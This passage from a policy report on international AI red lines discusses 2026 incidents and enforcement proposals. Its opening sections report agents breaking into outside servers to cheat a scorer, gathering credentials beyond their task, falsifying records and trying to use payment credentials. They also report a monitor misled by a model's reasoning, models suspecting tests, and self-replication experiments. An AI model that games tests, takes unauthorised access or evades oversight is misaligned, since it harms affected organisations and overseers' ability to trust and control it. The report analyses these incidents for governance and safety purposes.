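Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has "zero concerns" about these events. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable". He is largely right about prevention. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, and OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. Scientists who are far more worried than LeCun also want better containment. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports an open letter, signed by Hinton and Bengio but not by LeCun, that asks developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks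 at first. But a better sandbox would not have reduced the agents' ability to attack, only kept them contained, so his objection does not change the verdict on this line.

### Power-seeking

LeCun's other claim matters more for power-seeking. He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If they were only following instructions, it would be odd to accuse them of seeking power. The computer scientist Alan Woodward took a similar view in Scientific American and denied that the OpenAI agent had really run amok.

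The records only partly fit this. OpenAI had asked the agents to break into practice software, and many of them had impossible tasks. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Their aim was to pass the test, as instructed. But METR also found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. A few refused, and one called the break-in "clearly unethical".

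OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect "access, information, credentials, and other broadly useful capabilities" for the group. That is close to a textbook description of power-seeking. The agents took the access as a means to an end, but they still took it deliberately, and the Beijing wording doesn't require a system to want power for its own sake. They had no permission to take over another company's servers, and they took far more access than practice software required, so the increase was undue on either test.

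Access to servers is almost the only kind of power that a software agent can gain directly, so even a few days of it arguably counts as "power and influence".

The verdict that a system has crossed this line is based on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents. The Claude incidents are more marginal. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and no coordination between agents, but Mythos 5 did try to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which was a small, unauthorised attempt to get resources.

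### Deception

Researchers can test whether a model can deceive them by having one team instruct or train a model to hide an ability. A second team, which doesn't know whether it has been given such a model, then tries to find out. If the second team often fails, the model can mislead designers. This experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would hide an ability without being instructed or trained to.

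The 2026 incidents provide some evidence from outside such experiments. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent records it examined from the OpenAI test. The falsifications it noticed were small trials, and when agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. METR warned that it might have missed better forgeries.

The Anthropic incident is closer to the wording of the line. In July the company wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew this, saying that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It had found that Mythos 5 mostly carried on even as evidence grew clearer that its surroundings were real. The model's written reasoning also led one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems to classify the activity as not involving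 anything real, so that system would have missed the incident. Claude therefore did cause its designers to misunderstand how likely it was to attack real systems, at least for some weeks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but the line doesn't require one. The line does require that a system mislead its designers "consistently", and this was one misjudgement about a handful of runs.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would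 detect the risk if it were higher. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested.

None of this proves that a system can consistently mislead its designers, but it does mean that they could be misled without knowing it. That possibility weakens the other verdicts to different degrees. Deception can't change the fact that a system has copied itself, but the system may be able to do more than it showed. The verdict on power-seeking relies on the agents' written reasoning as evidence of their motives, and that reasoning may be incomplete. The possibility of deception most weakens the verdicts on lines that nobody has shown a system crossing. When a model does badly at a weapons task, or needs a researcher's help to improve its successor, the testers have to assume that it was trying.

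### When a test finds nothing

Even if a model is honest, failing to find a capability does not show that the model lacks it. Air and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 on their replication task 85 times, not counting refusals, and it never succeeded. Zero successes in 85 independent runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 3.5%. At that rate, if 1,200 agents (the number that used the message board at OpenAI) each tried once, about 40 would succeed. GPT-5.4, released four months after GPT-5.1, succeeded in a third of its runs.

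More runs would bring the 3.5% down, but only for the same model, instructions and tools. The Fudan group got its first result with weaker models than OpenAI and Google had tested, partly by giving those models better planning software.

Stronger evidence comes from showing that a system cannot do something it would need to do to cross the line. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses RepliBench in this way. If a model can't perform the component tasks, it probably can't replicate on its own, although passing all of them would not prove that it can. This argument depends on having the right list of components, because a model that always fails one task could still copy itself by a route that doesn't require that task.

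## Enforcing the lines, and the Cold War comparison

Even a conclusive test has no effect unless somebody can act on the result, so the Beijing signatories added a "Roadmap to Red Line Enforcement", which is longer than the five lines. Some national laws contain parts of it, but by early December 2026 no binding international agreement covered the lines.

### The enforcement plan

Governments would begin by registering AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. The IDAIS signatories wanted each government to know about the most advanced AI within its borders and to be able to stop people from distributing or running dangerous models.

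With a threshold based on computing power, a developer knows before training starts whether it must register. But small models can also cross a line. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The smallest model that copied itself in the Fudan University experiments had 14 billion parameters. If its developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, C comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so a register with that threshold would have missed it. A capability threshold would catch such a model, but only after someone had tested it. If the developer had already published the weights, the government could not recall the copies.

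National regulators would then adopt "globally aligned requirements", so that developers couldn't move to the most lenient country. Identical texts alone would not prevent this, because two regulators could interpret "unduly" or "substantially" differently. Governments are also far from agreeing on a text. In October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. The United States is keeping to self-regulation, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

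The plan's main sanction is the loss of access to global markets. International auditors would determine whether each country's regulations met the common standard. They would examine countries rather than companies, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national regulators and leaves them to oversee the airlines. Robert Trager of Oxford University, who signed the Beijing statement, had proposed a similar scheme with colleagues in 2023.

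The threat of losing market access would put heavy pressure on a small country whose companies need foreign customers, but much less on the United States or China, which have most of the leading developers and very large markets of their own. A country could also pass the audit with good laws that it doesn't apply. And the sanction barely affects systems that nobody sells. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in an internal test, and a company that used AI to build better AI could keep the result to itself for months. The signatories were too optimistic when they wrote that market access would "effectively" prevent anyone from developing prohibited systems.

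Regulators could instead judge each company directly. In September 2026 the EU demanded that AI companies prove they comply with safety requirements in order to operate there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*.

The Beijing plan also puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines. They could use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A regulator could refuse permission if the evidence was inconclusive.

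This standard would be hard to meet through testing alone. A developer needs about 30,000 runs without a violation to show, at 95% confidence, that a system crosses a line less than once in 10,000 runs. At that rate, a system that performed a million tasks a day could still cross a line 100 times a day. A mathematical proof would avoid this problem, but no developer has produced one for a large language model.

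The signatories wanted researchers to turn the lines into working tests before there was "a meaningful risk" of a system crossing them. The Fudan group first reported self-copying systems nine months after the statement.

Finally, developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This would pay for the research needed to meet the burden of proof. Developers could meet much of this target by relabelling existing work as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

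Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year. Singapore convened the scientists behind that document to encourage safety investment that keeps pace with capabilities, a looser aim than a one-third share.

The Beijing signatories also asked for multilateral institutions with "enforcement mechanisms" but didn't describe the mechanisms, so they left open who would act against a powerful state that failed its audit and carried on.

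### What scientists achieved in the Cold War

The signatories think this is possible because, in their words, "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The scientific part of that coordination began with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented in London in July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death that April. Russell, Einstein and nine other scientists warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they asked scientists to meet and assess the danger.

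Twenty-two people met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, was Chinese. The Pugwash Conferences grew out of this meeting. Participants came as individuals and talked in private, but many of them also advised their governments, so an argument that persuaded a scientist from the other side had some chance of reaching that side's leaders.

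Historians connect the Pugwash conferences mainly with two treaties. Verification was the hardest problem in the negotiations over a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. American negotiators wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and Soviet leaders feared spies. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea, but the two governments still couldn't agree on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed with Britain in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground.

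The other treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, allowed each side to defend only two sites against missiles. American scientists had argued that missile defences were dangerous because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but his government signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits Pugwash and related private meetings with helping to change Soviet minds. He also argues that outsiders struggled to gain influence in the centralised Soviet system, but that those who reached a leader could have a large effect. This gives some support to the IDAIS practice of presenting each statement to senior officials.

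Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the manifesto, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences. Gardels calls the IDAIS meetings a "similarly urgent exchange across divides".

Circumstances also helped the scientists a great deal, however. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, radioactive fallout had angered the public, and missile defences were expensive and unreliable. The treaties also did less than the phrase "avert catastrophe" suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the 1963 test ban than before it, and France and China refused to sign it. Fear of retaliation probably did more than any treaty to prevent a nuclear war. The signatories claim only that coordination "helped", which is fair.

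The Cold War process was also slow. The test ban came eight years after the manifesto, and the missile treaty came seventeen years after it. By contrast, in the tests by Air and colleagues, it took nine months for Anthropic's models to go from rarely succeeding at replication to usually succeeding.

### The ban that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is a much less encouraging precedent. It included no system of verification. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

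Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on biological weapons. The secret programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Its promoters included leading scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

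In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had taken part in Pugwash and had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, thought for years that this explanation was plausible. The truth emerged after a Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Meselson then led the team that traced the deaths to the laboratory. Contact between scientists had not exposed the cheating, and it may have helped the Soviet explanation persist.

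The missile treaty fared better because each side could monitor the other by satellite. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and the Soviets admitted this in 1989. A large radar is visible from space, but a fermentation tank looks the same whether it holds a vaccine or a weapon.

Like a fermentation tank, a data centre can be put to different uses that look the same from outside. A satellite can photograph the building but can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training an AI system's successor.

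Organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that states can cooperate despite "mutual distrust and hostility". Cold War rivals did sign that ban, but the Soviet Union broke it for about two decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better example, because its inspectors oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The inspectors still depend heavily on what governments declare.

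### How far the comparison holds

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that they agreed to limit, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so governments have to reach an agreement and then impose it on those companies. That may make enforcement easier, because a government can fine a company or close its data centre, while foreign governments had no such power over the Soviet Union.

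The ease of copying software is a more serious difference. Making a nuclear weapon requires rare material and a large industrial plant, while a thief with a model's weights can copy them without limit. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and inspectors could probably find that many. By the same calculation, training the 14-billion-parameter model from the Fudan experiments would have taken fewer than 500 chips. Controls on chips can support limits on the largest training runs, but they can't enforce the ban on replication.

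Commercial gain also makes restraint harder, because AI developers would lose revenue by accepting limits, whereas the superpowers saved money by limiting missile defence. In September 2026 Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

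The best reply to this objection is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the Global Call's organisers also cite. Governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals even though private companies were making them for profit. Governments also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside the agreement, a sanction very similar to the one in the Beijing plan. But the manufacturers could sell substitutes, while a company that stopped developing more capable AI might have nothing equally profitable to switch to.

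Rivalry between states was at least as bitter during the Cold War, but both sides expected to lose a nuclear war. A government that expects to win the race for advanced AI has less reason to accept limits. The summits of 2026 showed the United States and China moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). However, the two governments had agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, and their presidents discussed guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026. In September, concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for their next meeting, according to Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

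The Global Call's organisers argue that willing countries can go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the treaty banning landmines. That treaty is a poor model for AI, because most of the systems in question are American or Chinese.

Defenders of red lines have a stronger case when they argue that better verification is achievable. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain the development and release of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong suggests that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere develop checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. Such checks would address one reason the United States rejected a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, which was that inspections might reveal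 companies' secrets. Dong concedes that it would be "naive" to expect verification to remove politics, since people would still have to decide where the red lines go.

### How the proposal developed

IT-Online reported that the IDAIS scientists devoted their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, to enforcing the Beijing lines. They added that governments, besides auditing national rules, should require independent audits of developers, with access to their staff, systems and records. Developers of the most capable models would submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community. Governments could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it.

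The IDAIS participants in Venice also proposed an international body of national safety authorities, which would agree on emergency plans and on "tripwires" that trigger a response. They wanted new funds for research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips. Restricted market access remained the penalty for countries that did not comply, so the plan lacked an effective way to enforce compliance by a great power with a large market of its own.

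In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to make systems safe from the outset instead of adding safeguards later, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference there that month, but *World AI Conference Recap* describes its details and timetable as vague. The scientists met again in London in April 2026 and paid more attention to cyber threats.

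The Global Call for AI Red Lines took the idea to the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Under a treaty, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

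The organisers' own timetable was less ambitious than the headline demand. They envisaged that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly might invite negotiations, or a group of willing states might start them. The campaign's scope was also growing. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by The Future Society, one of the two organisations that manage the campaign, covers most of the Beijing dangers as well as manipulation, children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights. Each added topic makes it harder to present red lines as the minimum on which all states can agree.

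### The autumn of 2026

The summer's break-ins made red lines a subject of ordinary diplomacy. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries involved in AI development and its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

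Two weeks later, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The next day, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither the United States nor China was an original signatory. The signatories asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents and, possibly, an international institution to set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This response is much milder than the immediate shutdown that scientists demanded at Ditchley Park in 2023.

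Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI when he was at the UN that same week. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked every country to license AI companies, exclude unsafe ones from its market and halt recursive self-improvement. His proposal is close to the Beijing plan, but it aims the sanctions at companies. AI Safety Connect, which Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) describes as bringing together policymakers, companies and academics, issued its own statement on recursive self-improvement on 24 September, the day Aguirre's appeared. Four days later, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders' call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute with the demand in his title, *We must pressure AI companies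 to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

The American alternative was a one-page White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

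About 400 scientists from 34 countries replied on 13 October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* also reports that two days earlier the Trump administration had lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. An international inspectorate would be just as vulnerable if a government told its companies not to cooperate.

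On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, went somewhat further in Paris. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluation, independent evaluation by third parties, and "strict compliance" with standards that national authorities set or recognise. The list of urgent priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification", which the Canadian version's list omits.

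On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Perplexity would also be a poor substitute for the Beijing lines, because small models with unremarkable general ability can already copy themselves.

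One binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It commits its members to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not regulate the technology itself and contains none of the Beijing lines.

On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His deadline is about eleven months after the Global Call's. A week later EU ministers proposed a global agreement to control the development of AI, as Charter 97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported, but negotiators still had no treaty text to work from.
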